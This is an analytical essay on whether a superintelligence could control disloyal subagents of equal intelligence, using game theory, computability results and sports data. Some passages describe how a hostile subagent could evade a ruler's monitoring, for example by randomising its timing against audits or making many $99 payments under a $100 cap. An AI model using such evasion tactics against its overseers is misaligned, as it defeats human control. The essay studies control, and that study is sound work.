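# Could a superintelligence control its own disloyal parts? The limits of modelling an equally intelligent opponent

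## The argument and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Philosophers and AI researchers have long discussed whether such a system could take lasting power over the world, and part of that question is whether it could control its own parts. A very capable AI would probably work through many parts, copies or departments. Some of these might become subagents, which are parts that have their own aims and can act on them. According to one argument, if a few subagents turned corrupt or hostile, the whole system could not control them, because no agent can perfectly model another as intelligent as itself.

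A lasting power of this kind is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A singleton may contain many kinds of agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He added that one might last for ever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies became good enough to stop internal challenges from emerging.

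### Tivy's case against the singleton

The writer Wolf Tivy thinks a singleton cannot exist. In his essay *God Hates Singletons* (Palladium, December 2023), he argues that no mind or state can fully unify itself, and that anything large enough to rule the world would break up from within.

Tivy finds two sources of division. The first is uncertainty. A civilisation may not know whether to build on industrial technology or on something more organic and ecological, and it can only find out by building both and comparing them. Once both exist, they compete for space and resources, and the disagreement over which is better becomes a conflict between rival camps. The second source is specialisation. Intelligence agencies, military branches, industries and powerful cities each have their own politics. Tivy allows that they might all agree on ultimate values, but their practical incentives would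 still conflict. A singleton by definition has no outside rival to unite its factions, so each turns its ambition to gaining independence from the others.

A ruler at the top of such a system, even a superintelligent one, then faces a dilemma. Either he will "lose his touch as the system adapts to evade him", or he will absorb so much of its chaos that he cannot stay coherent himself. The reasoning seems to be that a ruler governs through a simplified picture of his subordinates, who learn what it leaves out. He can fill in the gaps only by reproducing their quarrels in his own thinking, where the quarrels continue. He is left with a kind of internal diplomacy, which keeps the peace for as long as peace suits the parts' material incentives.

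Tivy supports his argument with the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which spent two decades looking for designs of agents that would provably stay stable and unified. Such an agent could cooperate with its own copies and subagents, so that, in Tivy's example, its "us-west" and "us-east" data centres would not end up in an armed disagreement. MIRI's researchers hoped that two AIs able to verify each other's source code could each prove that the other would cooperate. Tivy reports that the attempts ran into theorems on the limits of formal reasoning, including Gödel's and Löb's, and he concludes that it "seems" impossible for any consistent system of calculation to fully model its own consequences. This wording is much more cautious than the section's heading, which states flatly that no singleton is possible.

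Tivy also argues in the essay that any system of values goes out of date as it changes the world around it, and he ends with theology. The claim about disloyal parts does not depend on either.

### The argument in steps

Tivy does not number his premises, and one of them he leaves unspoken. Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. **A large mind needs capable parts.** It has more to do than one undivided process can do, so it must delegate to parts that can think for themselves. The case of an agent that must trust a part as able as itself tests this premise, by asking on what terms such delegation could work.
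2. **Some of the parts will have other aims.** Specialised work and rival hypotheses give them interests that diverge from those of the whole. Two cases bear on this: one mind run as many copies, where it is in dispute whether copies would form factions at all, and many instances of one language model.
3. **Controlling a part requires modelling it.** To keep a subagent in line, the ruler must be able to work out what it will do. This is the unspoken premise. The inspector who faces clever officials tests it, and so does the computation spread over parts that may lie.
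4. **No agent can perfectly model an equal.** The tests are two programs that try to predict each other and two players who learn each other's strategy.
5. **So control fails.** The ruler cannot fully master parts that are as intelligent as itself. The inspector, the lying parts and the language-model instances all bear on this conclusion directly, since in each of them one can look at how the parts behave and leave aside how well anyone foresaw it.

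The argument holds together only if "capable" and "modelling" keep the same meaning throughout. "Capable" in the first premise must mean about as capable as whatever does the governing, because the fourth premise concerns only equals. "Modelling" in the third premise must mean perfect modelling, as it does in the fourth. If a rough model were enough for control, the lack of a perfect one would not matter.

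The fourth premise also goes a little beyond what Tivy wrote, since he speaks of a system that cannot model itself, not one that cannot model an equal. But the two claims are close. If a part can carry out every computation that the ruler can, the ruler would find it about as hard to hold a complete model of the part as a complete model of itself. Size is also a problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from MIRI, that traditional theories of rational action place the agent outside its environment, where it can model everything in full detail. A real agent is inside the world, and its models have to fit there too. A ruler whose parts are as large as itself has no spare room for a full-scale replica of each.

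### Bounded rationality

Economic theories of choice long assumed that thinking takes no time or effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational agent in those theories as having complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve the optimisation problem that identifies the best one. Most formal models also assume that the agent knows everything that follows logically from what it already knows. The statistician Leonard Savage showed how odd this assumption is with the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. Under the theory, the bettor must compute the digit even when doing so costs more than the prize.

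In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed a theory that replaces perfect rationality with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity an organism actually has. Two years later he named the idea bounded rationality. One of his examples is a man selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next. He cannot find the best price, so he sets an acceptable one, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it.

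Simon's other example is chess. From a position in the middle of a game, the next sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon took two such positions and looked only for moves that led towards a clearly won game, checking the opponent's possible replies. He examined fewer than 100 variations in each.

Even a superintelligence would be bounded. It would have a compute budget, meaning a limit on the computing steps and memory it may use before it must act, and any steps it used to model one of its parts would be unavailable for other work. A ruler with ten thousand subagents therefore has to decide how much attention to give each one. This problem is more ordinary than the one in premise 4 and would arise even if premise 4 were false.

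### The principal-agent problem

In economists' terms, a ruler is a principal and its parts are agents. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who may have other aims and information that the principal lacks. The popular background paper to the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics, awarded for work on contract theory, describes the standard case, which is employment. An employer cannot directly observe what an employee does and sees only an imperfect measure of performance, such as sales, which depends on effort but also on the weather and the state of the market. Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell each showed in 1979 that the best contract ties pay to every outcome that could carry information about what the employee did.

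The employer in this theory never finds out exactly what the employee did. He sets incentives so that the employee does better by working than by shirking, and he accepts some error. Tivy also thinks that incentives hold a large system together, but he is more pessimistic, concluding that the peace lasts only while the incentives happen to favour it. A contract theorist would ask who sets the incentives and what the principal can observe when setting them.

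### What "equal" can mean

Premise 4 concerns two equally intelligent agents. Agents can be equally intelligent in at least four different ways, and an agent can match another in one of them while falling far short in the rest.

They may have an *equal compute budget*. Two chess programs on identical machines, with the same time on the clock, are equals in this sense even if one wins every game.

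Two programs may belong to an *equal class of program*, which means that each can carry out the same kinds of computation as the other, given enough time. A calculator that can only add and multiply can never run a chess program, no matter how much time it has. Two general-purpose computers can each run anything the other can, given enough memory, even if one is a thousand times slower.

*Equal skill at a task* means getting equally good results at it. Two chess players who each win half of their games against the other are equally skilled at chess, even if one calculates and the other relies on remembered positions. One may still be much better than the other at poker.

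The last term is *equal information*. Nachbar (2023), in *Game Theory Basics I*, a set of university lecture notes, describes games of incomplete information, in which the players do not have common knowledge of one another's payoffs. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two equally skilled poker players are no longer equals once one of them sees the other's hand. The most extreme case is source access, the ability to read, copy and run another agent's program as well as watch how it behaves.

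The cases differ in which of these are equal. Officials who match their inspector in skill know more than he does about their own conduct. The instances of a language model are running copies of one AI system, so they belong to the same class of program, but each has its own context and memory, and so its own information.

In the essay *Diagonalization*, Habryka (2025) calls one agent "strictly more competent" than another if it can easily predict everything the other will do, including how the other will react to the attempt. Habryka argues that to exploit an opponent, an agent has to learn enough about the opponent's inner workings to build a model, use the model to make predictions, and then find the inputs that reliably produce the behaviour it wants. Building the model depends mostly on information, while running it depends on compute. A part could therefore match its ruler's compute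 and still be predictable to it, if the ruler could read the part's source code but the part could not read the ruler's. One commenter on the essay doubted that agents can usefully be ranked by size in this way.

### Matching pennies

Much of the argument about prediction reduces to a simple game between two players, Even and Odd. Each secretly turns a penny to heads or tails, and then both show their coins. If the coins match, Even wins Odd's penny; if they differ, Odd wins Even's. The table gives Even's gain first and Odd's second.

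| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The two numbers in each cell add up to zero, so whatever one player gains the other loses. In the terms of Tivy's essay, Even is the ruler, who wants to look where the subagent is misbehaving, and Odd is the subagent, who wants to misbehave where the ruler is not looking.

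No fixed choice is safe. If Odd always shows heads and Even finds out, Even shows heads too and wins a penny every round. A player can avoid this with a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose Odd shows heads with probability *q*. Even then gains on average *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 by showing heads, and 1 − 2*q* by showing tails. At *q* = 0.7, Even should always show heads, and will gain an average of 0.4 pennies a round. At *q* = ½, both averages are zero, and Even cannot do better. Likewise, if Even tosses a fair coin, Odd cannot push Even's average below zero. Nachbar states the general theorem that every zero-sum game of this kind has a value, an average payoff that one player can guarantee whatever the other does, while the other can guarantee to concede no more. In matching pennies the value is zero. The guarantee holds even against a superintelligence,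 provided it cannot see the coin toss in advance.

The game also illustrates a narrow version of premise 4, that two players cannot both predict each other perfectly and exploit those predictions in the same game. If they could, Even would copy Odd's choice and Odd would choose the opposite of Even's, but no pair of coins satisfies both. Habryka gives the same argument for rock-paper-scissors. Whether one of two equals could predict the other is a separate question, and the answer depends on which kind of equality is meant.

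### Predicting, defeating and controlling

*Exact prediction* means naming in advance the action another agent will take, every time. In Nachbar's example from *The Simpsons*, Bart always plays rock. His sister Lisa knows this, so she plays paper and wins.

*Statistical prediction* only requires estimating how often something will happen, not when it will happen or who will do it. A car insurer can estimate how many of its 100,000 customers will have an accident this year without knowing which ones. Statistical prediction is also possible in matching pennies, because people who try to imitate a coin switch between heads and tails too often. A practised opponent can guess right more than half the time without ever being sure of the next choice.

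*Defeating* an opponent means beating it in a contest. A grandmaster will almost certainly beat a club player without being able to write down the club player's moves beforehand. In Simon's account of chess, a player looks for a move that leads to a won position against every reply, and once he has found it, it does not matter which reply comes.

*Control*, finally, means getting acceptable behaviour from a part, whether or not anyone can predict its individual actions. A shopkeeper who compares the cash in the till with the receipts each evening cannot predict what her cashier will do from minute to minute, but she can make theft not worth the risk. The discussion of the inspector's case will have to answer questions like how often she has to count and what happens when the cashier is as shrewd as she is.

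Prediction, control and defeat can each occur without the others. A parent may predict exactly that a two-year-old will refuse to go to bed and still be unable to prevent it. An army can defeat another and then fail to govern the country it has taken. Tivy's dictator who loses his touch has stopped predicting his subordinates. When they evade him, he has lost control of them, and if they win a war against him, they have defeated him. The essay moves from failed prediction to defeat within two paragraphs, and it relies on premise 3 to do so.

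## Two equal programs that try to predict each other

Suppose that Even and Odd, the two players of matching pennies, are computer programs. Even still wins when the coins match, and Odd wins when they differ. Both programs are deterministic, meaning each always does the same thing with the same input. Neither can choose at random, so for now neither can use a mixed strategy. Each can read the other's source code, and at first neither has any limit on time or memory. If no agent can perfectly model an equal, this game should show why.

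### The proof by contradiction

Two players of matching pennies cannot both predict each other perfectly and exploit their predictions, because Even would match Odd's coin while Odd reversed Even's. If *e* and *o* are their choices, then *e* = *o* and *o* = not-*e*, so *e* = not-*e*, which is impossible. When two programs try this, at least one must predict wrongly or never finish its prediction.

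The contradiction arises only if both programs act on their predictions. Suppose Even always shows heads, while Odd predicts Even's choice and shows the opposite, tails. Even could also contain a routine that works this out from the two programs and prints a correct forecast of Odd's coin before every round. Each program would then predict the other perfectly, but Even would lose every round because it doesn't use its forecast to choose its own coin.

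### The regress

The proof shows that something must go wrong, but not what happens when the programs run. Suppose each predicts by simulation, running a copy of the other program step by step and noting which coin it shows. Even starts a copy of Odd, which immediately starts a copy of Even, which starts another copy of Odd, and so on. Every copy waits for the one inside it, and there is no innermost copy to supply an answer. Both programs run forever without showing a coin.

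A cleverer method than simulation might seem to offer a way out. The diagonal argument shows that no method works against every program. Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, give a short version of it. (They also speculate that free will comes from outside physics, but the proof does not rely on that.) Suppose there were a perfect predictor *A*. For any program *S* and any input *i*, *A*(*S*, *i*) gives in finite time the output, 0 or 1, that *S* will produce on *i*. With *A* in hand, a programmer can write a program *R* that takes the description *p* of any program, asks *A* what that program would do with its own description as input, and outputs the opposite:

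- *R*(*p*) = 1 if *A*(*p*, *p*) = 0
- *R*(*p*) = 0 if *A*(*p*, *p*) = 1

When *R* is given its own description, it outputs 1 if *A* predicts 0, and 0 if *A* predicts 1. So *A* is either wrong about *R* or never answers. The name comes from a table with a row for every program and a column for every description. *R* reverses each entry on the diagonal, so its row would have to differ from every row in the table, including its own. Alan Turing used the same kind of reasoning in 1936 to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever halt.

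*R* contains *A* and has to run it to the end before doing a little more, so *R* always needs slightly more time than *A*. A larger predictor with time to run both *A* and *R* may predict *R* without difficulty. The argument shows only that each predictor fails on some program, which may be a different program for each predictor.

### A thousand steps each

Real programs have to stop, so suppose Even and Odd can each run for at most 1,000 steps, and simulating one step of the other program takes ten steps. A program that runs out of steps shows heads.

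Even can now simulate at most 100 steps of Odd. If Odd makes its choice after 60 steps, Even can predict it in 600 steps and win, however clever Odd's steps were. If Odd uses its whole budget, Even would need 10,000 steps to simulate it and can complete only a tenth of the simulation.

If both programs simulate each other, the nested simulations soon run out of steps. Even's 1,000 steps are enough to run 100 steps of Odd. In those 100 steps, the simulated Odd runs 10 steps of Even, which in turn runs one step of Odd. No simulated copy reaches a decision. Both programs run out of steps and show heads, the default their programmers chose, so Even wins the penny without having predicted anything. If Odd's default had been tails, Odd would have won.

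The two programs cannot both finish simulating each other, however many steps they use. Let *E* be the number of steps Even uses before it shows its coin, and *O* the number Odd uses. Even can finish simulating Odd only if *E* ≥ 10*O*, and Odd can finish simulating Even only if *O* ≥ 10*E*. Together these require *E* ≥ 100*E*, which is false for every positive number. Faster simulation would not help. Even if simulating one step took only one step, each program would need at least one more to choose a coin based on its prediction, so *E* would have to be larger than *O* and *O* larger than *E*.

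This partly supports the fourth premise. When both programs have a budget of 1,000 steps, either can easily prevent the other from simulating it by using more than 100 of them. But a program can sometimes be predicted from its code without being simulated. For example, a program that counts to 990 and then shows heads uses nearly its whole budget, but anyone who reads the code can see what it will do.

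The time hierarchy theorem, a result in complexity theory (the study of how much time and memory problems require), limits such shortcuts. It shows that a computer with substantially more time can solve problems that no program can solve with less. One of these problems is predicting what an arbitrary program will do within a given number of steps. Scott Aaronson (2013), a computer scientist, gives illustrative figures in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. If *n* is the length of the input, some program can simulate any program of *n*² steps in about *n*²·⁰⁰⁰¹ steps, but none can do it in significantly fewer than *n*². For an input of length 1,000, *n*²·⁰⁰⁰¹ is less than 0.1 per cent larger than *n*². This comparison leaves out constant factors such as the ten-for-one slowdown, which in practice would matter much more than the difference in the exponent.

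So no predictor can handle every program and always take much less time than the program itself. The inequalities for Even and Odd did not show this, because they covered only simulation. The theorem does not rule out predicting a particular program quickly, such as the one that counts to 990, or predicting any program with somewhat more time than it takes to run. It describes how running time grows as inputs get longer, so it cannot settle what is possible in a game of exactly 1,000 steps.

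### The person who defies prediction

Philosophers had a similar dispute about people. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predictor cannot fully predict its own future. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009), Rummens and Cuypers write that some of his arguments rely on the idea that a machine cannot describe its own activity of describing. Another uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to suggest that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers answer that an engineer could build a predictor that prints an error message whenever it is given a mathematical question, and the error message would be perfectly predictable. They add that Popper himself seems to have had doubts about his arguments.

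Donald MacKay, writing from 1960 onwards, was more interested in belief. Suppose a scientist examines your brain and predicts that you will order tea. If you came to believe the prediction, your brain would change, and the prediction might no longer fit it. MacKay concluded that your choice is "logically indeterminate" until you make it. Rummens and Cuypers object that he counted a prediction as true only if it would have held whether or not the person heard and believed it. This is a strange requirement, because if you order tea without hearing the prediction, the scientist was still right.

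In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Michael Scriven (1965) argued that a chooser can defeat a predictor even if the predictor keeps his prediction secret. Scriven's chooser cares more about falsifying the prediction than about which option he gets. He has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what follows from it before he must choose, so he derives the prediction himself and does something else. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information, however much there is, must yield either a false prediction or none. He compared this result with Gödel's theorem, because each addition to the predictor's knowledge makes new predictions possible but leaves others out of reach. He also thought it would be simple to program a computer to behave like his chooser.

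Scriven's conditions are demanding, and he discussed what happens when they fail. The predictor can succeed if the chooser is mistaken about what the predictor knows. Scriven advised a predictor with secret information about an opponent not to act on it until the stakes are high, because the opponent will then notice and change his behaviour. He also pointed out that a chooser with *n* options can falsify at most *n* − 1 different predictions. In matching pennies Odd can falsify only one, so if two observers make opposite predictions about Odd's coin, one of them must be right.

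The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in their 1966 paper *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They pointed out that Scriven's argument needs two conditions to hold at once. The predictor must be able to do enough calculation to finish his prediction, since otherwise his failure shows only that he was badly equipped. The avoider, their name for the chooser, must be able to do enough to duplicate that prediction. But how much each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven had assumed, without noticing, that some pair of amounts would be enough for both. Lewis and Richardson called this assumption the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to accept it. It fails in the thousand-step game, where the two requirements are *E* ≥ 10*O* and *O* ≥ 10*E*.

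They traced the mistake to an ambiguity in ordinary language. The claim that the predictor and the avoider can both do enough calculation is true if it means that a predictor could in principle do enough against any given avoider, and an avoider could in principle do enough against any given predictor. But Scriven needed it to mean that both can do enough against each other. If the predictor finishes and the avoider does not, the prediction comes true, and if the predictor does not finish, he has to guess.

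Scriven could have tried to rescue his argument with an avoider who has no limits and delays his choice until he has worked out the prediction. Lewis and Richardson agreed that nobody could predict such a person. But if the avoider can be unlimited, so can the predictor, and then neither ever stops calculating, unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all. This is the simulation regress with people instead of programs. Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

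Rummens and Cuypers think this reply misses the point, because speed does not matter in one version of the paradox. In that version, the predictor must write down its prediction, 0 or 1, at a fixed time, and the target reads it. The target can be a simple device that outputs 1 when it reads 0 and 0 when it reads 1. A correct prediction *P* would have to satisfy *P* = not-*P*, which is impossible even with unlimited computing power.

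Suppose the predictor defaults to writing 0. The target will then output 1, and the predictor can work this out in advance, as can any outside observer. Scriven was therefore mistaken to infer that the available information implies no correct prediction. It implies one, but the predictor cannot write it down without making it wrong.

Lewis and Richardson's argument is stronger than Scriven's in his own case, where the prediction stays secret and the avoider has to compute it. Rummens and Cuypers's version is sound, but it assumes that the avoider is told the prediction. A ruler trying to predict a subagent has little reason to tell it the prediction.

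### Wolpert's theorems

David Wolpert turned the contradiction in matching pennies into a theorem about physical devices of any kind. *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* (2000) begins with the set of all possible histories of the universe. Wolpert defines a computer as anything with inputs and outputs that answers questions about which history is the real one. It could be a laptop, a laptop together with its user, or a group of people. One computer can predict another if, for every yes-or-no question about the second computer's answer, some input to the first guarantees that it will reply correctly.

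His central theorem is that two computers cannot each predict the other. In the proof, the first computer has to predict the second's answer, and the second has to give the opposite of the first's answer. As in the game between Even and Odd, at least one must be wrong.

The theorem holds even for infinitely fast computers with unlimited time, and even if the input includes the correct answer. It needs two assumptions. The first is that the computers are "distinguishable", meaning that any input to one can occur together with any input to the other. The second is that prediction must be infallible, so two computers could still both be right nearly all the time if people seldom asked them the clashing pair of questions together.

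The theorem also allows prediction in one direction. Wolpert constructs a pair of computers in which one predicts the other, and then a chain in which a third predicts the first. This is closer to what a ruler would want, since he needs to predict his subagents but doesn't need them to predict him.

In a later version, Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, simplifies the definitions, which, like those of 2000, cover observation and memory as well as prediction. An "inference device" now has only a setup, which fixes the question, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. It *weakly infers* a quantity if, for every question of the form "does the quantity have this value?", some setup guarantees the right conclusion. Wolpert illustrates this with a grid that has a purple and a yellow particle at each point. Each particle has a spin that points up or down. The purple device's setup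 picks a row, and its conclusion is the spin of the purple particle there. The yellow device's setup picks a column, and its conclusion is the spin of the yellow particle. A grid with two rows and two columns is enough:

| | Yellow device set to column 1 | Yellow device set to column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Purple device set to row 1** | spins the same | spins the same |
| **Purple device set to row 2** | spins opposite | spins opposite |

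In row 1 the purple spin always matches the yellow one, so the purple device correctly answers "does the yellow spin point up?" In row 2 the spins always differ, so it correctly answers "does the yellow spin point down?" The purple device therefore infers the yellow one. For the yellow device to infer the purple one, it would need one column in which the spins always match and another in which they always differ. But every column crosses both rows, so it contains one cell where the spins match and one where they differ. The same problem arises in a larger grid.

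The grid also shows why this form of the theorem requires the devices to be distinguishable, meaning that their setups can vary independently. If a physical link allowed row 1 to occur only with column 1, and row 2 only with column 2, the other two cells would drop out and each device could infer the other. The theorem may therefore not apply to two parts of one system that share a common setup.

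Wolpert also defines *strong inference*, in which one device can work out another's conclusion for every possible setup of that other device, much as a general-purpose computer can emulate another machine. No two devices can strongly infer each other, and this result does not require them to be distinguishable. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates the result in the same form.

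### A predictor with more computing power

Aaronson holds that arguments of this kind do not rule out one agent, Alice, predicting another, Bob, as long as she has somewhat more computing power than he does and does not tell him her prediction before he acts. She can prove afterwards that she knew what he would do. She could seal her prediction in an envelope for Bob to open once he has chosen, or send him a cryptographic commitment, a coded message that she cannot change later, and give him the key after he chooses. Aaronson considers the interesting obstacle to be physical, since Alice may be unable to gather enough information about Bob's brain without damaging it. A ruler with access to a program's source code can copy it exactly, so it does not have this problem.

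In the thousand-step game, Alice needs an advantage of about ten to one. If Even has 10,001 steps, it can use 10,000 to simulate all 1,000 of Odd's and the last to show its coin, so it wins every round. Access to Even's source code and a routine for defying predictions would not help Odd, because working out Even's prediction would take more than 100,000 steps and Odd has only 1,000.

Even also has to finish in time, so if both programs start together, it must run more than ten times as fast as Odd. A ruler may find it easier to pause the subagent, run a copy of it and look at the result before deciding whether to let the original continue. In the terms of Lewis and Richardson's argument, only the avoider then has a deadline.

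The simulated copy of a subagent must receive the same inputs as the original, and some of these may come from other subagents that the ruler has not simulated. The ruler also has limited computing power. At ten of its own steps per simulated step, a ruler with a million steps can simulate a hundred subagents that use 1,000 steps each. To foresee everything its subagents do, it would need ten times as much computing power as all of them together, and the system would spend most of its resources on simulating its own parts. It is more realistic for the ruler to simulate only selected subagents.

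Aaronson's point does not refute the fourth premise for exact equals, but it suggests that exact equality is a special case. A subagent with a tenth of the ruler's compute budget could still be far more intelligent than any human. Tivy's argument requires the ruler to depend on parts that match it in computing power, which does not follow from the need for capable parts alone.

### A program that contains its own description

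Tivy also doubted that a system can fully model itself. One reason for such a doubt is the worry that a complete description of a program, if the program contained it, would have to include a description of the description, then a description of that, and so on without end. Programmers know how to avoid this. A *quine* is a program that prints its own complete text, and one can write a simple quine in English:

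> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will print an exact copy of the whole line. This works because the line uses the same words in two ways, once as an instruction and once as text to copy. The quoted part is only a portion of the line, but it contains enough for the instruction to rebuild the whole.

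Stephen Kleene had proved a general version of this in 1938, known as the recursion theorem. For any computable procedure *f* that works on a program's description *p* and an input *x*, there is a program *e* that, on input *x*, gives the same result as *f*(*e*, *x*). This means a programmer can include the instruction "obtain my own source code" in any program, and the program can then do anything with that code that a computer can do. This answers the worry about endless descriptions, at least for a program's source code. The source code does not include the contents of the program's memory, which change as it runs.

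The program cannot use this description to simulate itself faster than it runs. If it obtains its code and starts simulating itself from the beginning, the simulated copy soon reaches the same instruction and starts simulating another copy. If simulating one step takes ten steps, the program will have simulated only 100 of its own steps by the time it has taken 1,000, and the simulation will keep falling further behind.

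Kleene's theorem also guarantees that there is a program *e* that predicts its own output by running itself on the same input, and then outputs the opposite. If *e* ever produced an output, that output would have to be its own opposite, so *e* runs for ever.

A program can still establish many facts about its own future without simulating itself. If it contains a counter that stops it after 1,000 steps, it can inspect its code and conclude that it will stop. An agent that has to trust a part as able as itself faces the separate problem of whether it may rely on conclusions that the part has proved.

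### Proving what a program will do

A ruler could also try to prove things about its subagents by reading their code. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, appears to be an obstacle. It applies to any property of what a program does, rather than how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

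The proof is short for the property "sometimes shows tails". Suppose a checker could detect this property in every program. For any program *M*, we can write a new program that runs *M* to the end, ignores its output, then shows tails. The new program shows tails exactly when *M* halts. The checker could therefore tell whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. If a program contains no instruction for showing tails and no way of creating one, a reader can prove at once that it never shows tails, even if it would run for a billion years. A checker can also be right whenever it answers "yes" or "no" if it is allowed to answer "cannot tell", though Rice's theorem guarantees that it will give that answer for some programs. A ruler that is free to choose its subagents can refuse to run those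 programs, but it will lose some harmless ones along with the dangerous ones.

When a program has a strict limit on steps, the main obstacle to predicting it is the number of possible inputs, not the theorem. Anyone can find out what it will do within 1,000 steps on a given input by running it for 1,000 steps. But an input of just 100 binary digits can take about 10³⁰ values, far too many to try one by one, even for a ruler with much more computing power than its subagents. A proof can sometimes cover all of them at once.

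A programmer may be able to prove a limit on what a subagent does without examining the subagent itself. Suppose the programmer encloses a subagent that makes payments in a small program that blocks any payment above $100. If the subagent has no other way to send money and cannot alter the enclosing program, the programmer can prove that no payment above $100 will ever go out. The proof holds even if the subagent is dishonest or more intelligent than the programmer. The programmer can therefore control the subagent without predicting it, which the third premise assumed was impossible. But the proof covers only the rule the programmer wrote, so a hostile subagent could still make a thousand payments of $99.

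## Two equal players who learn each other's strategy

In the games so far, Even and Odd could read each other's source code. Most opponents have less information. A poker player or a general, for example, sees only what the other side has done before. Suppose that Even and Odd now play matching pennies for thousands of rounds without seeing each other's code. Each remembers every coin both have shown and may choose at random. The fourth premise then becomes the claim that an agent cannot learn an equal's strategy by watching it play.

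### A coin that no predictor can beat

Let *p* be the probability that Even shows heads and *q*, as before, the probability that Odd does. The coins match with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so Even's average gain per round is

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

If Odd favours heads, so that *q* is above ½, Even does best to show heads every time. Odd's best reply is to show tails every time. Even should then switch to tails, and Odd back to heads. The switching stops only at *p* = *q* = ½, where neither player can gain by changing only its own probability. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

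If Even has a better method that predicts Odd's coin correctly in a fraction *a* of the rounds, Even can play whatever it predicts and gain 2*a* − 1 pennies a round on average, which is 0.2 pennies at 60 per cent accuracy. But if Odd flips a fair coin, every method is right half the time, so a vast model of Odd's psychology does no better than forecasting heads every time.

Tossing a coin keeps Odd safe, but it wins nothing on average, even against an opponent who favours one side. Odd also needs randomness that Even cannot reproduce. Many programs use a pseudo-random generator, which computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number. An opponent who found out both the generator and the number could compute every later toss.

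A disloyal subagent can also protect itself by choosing at random, but only among options it values about equally. If it wants one particular file, it gains nothing by tossing a coin between that file and a worthless one. It can still randomise when it makes its attempt, and the ruler can randomise when it checks, as in random audits.

### Penalty kicks between experts

People are bad at imitating coins, so one may doubt whether real opponents ever reach this kind of equilibrium. Penalty kicks in football are a good place to check. The ball takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal line, which is too fast for a goalkeeper to wait and see where it is going, so kicker and goalkeeper in effect choose a side at the same moment. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found that professionals come remarkably close to equilibrium play. ("Minimax" is the name of the theorem about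 the value of zero-sum games, which John von Neumann proved.)

Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches between September 1995 and June 2000, over 90% of them from league matches in Italy, Spain and England. Right-footed kickers shoot more often to the goalkeeper's right, and left-footed kickers to his left. Palacios-Huerta calls this the kicker's natural side. The table shows the percentage of kicks that scored, counting shots down the middle as shots to the natural side.

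| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots to his weaker side** | 58.3 | 95.0 |
| **Kicker shoots to his natural side** | 92.9 | 69.9 |

The goalkeeper should dive to the weaker side with the probability *g* that makes both of the kicker's options equally good, because otherwise the kicker could exploit the better one:

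58.3*g* + 95.0(1 − *g*) = 92.9*g* + 69.9(1 − *g*)

This gives *g* = 0.42. In the data, goalkeepers dived to the weaker side 42.3 per cent of the time. The corresponding calculation for kickers gives 38.5 per cent, and they shot to their weaker side 40.0 per cent of the time. The theory forecasts these frequencies to within two percentage points, but it doesn't forecast individual kicks.

Individual players can be predictable even when the averages show no pattern, so Palacios-Huerta tested each of the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had taken part in at least 30 penalties separately. In equilibrium, a player should succeed equally often on both sides. If this were true of all 42 players, a statistical test at the 5 per cent level would still reject it for about two of them by chance, and the actual number was three. A player's choices should also be independent of one another. The test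 for this counts runs, unbroken series of choices of the same side, because a player who switches too often produces too many. It rejected independence for two players, about as many as expected by chance. This is striking because professionals keep written records of their opponents' past penalties and have a strong incentive to look for patterns.

With 30 to 50 kicks per player, though, the individual tests can miss large differences in success rate. One goalkeeper kept out 13 per cent of penalties when he dived to one side and 35 per cent when he dived to the other, yet the test did not reject the hypothesis that his success rates were equal. Pooling the players makes such differences easier to detect. Palacios-Huerta calculated that if all goalkeepers had split their dives evenly, the joint test on the kickers would have had a 70 per cent chance of detecting it.

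Larger samples from other sports show professionals falling short of equilibrium play. In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt (2009) examined more than three million pitches in major-league baseball and 125,000 choices between running and passing in American football. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, teams passed too seldom, and in both sports the choices alternated more than random ones would. Correcting these errors might win a baseball team up to two more games a year. Practice does seem to matter. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) gave professional footballers a laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick, and they played very close to equilibrium, much closer than college students did. Human experts thus leave their opponents a small statistical edge, which a program with a good source of randomness could avoid.

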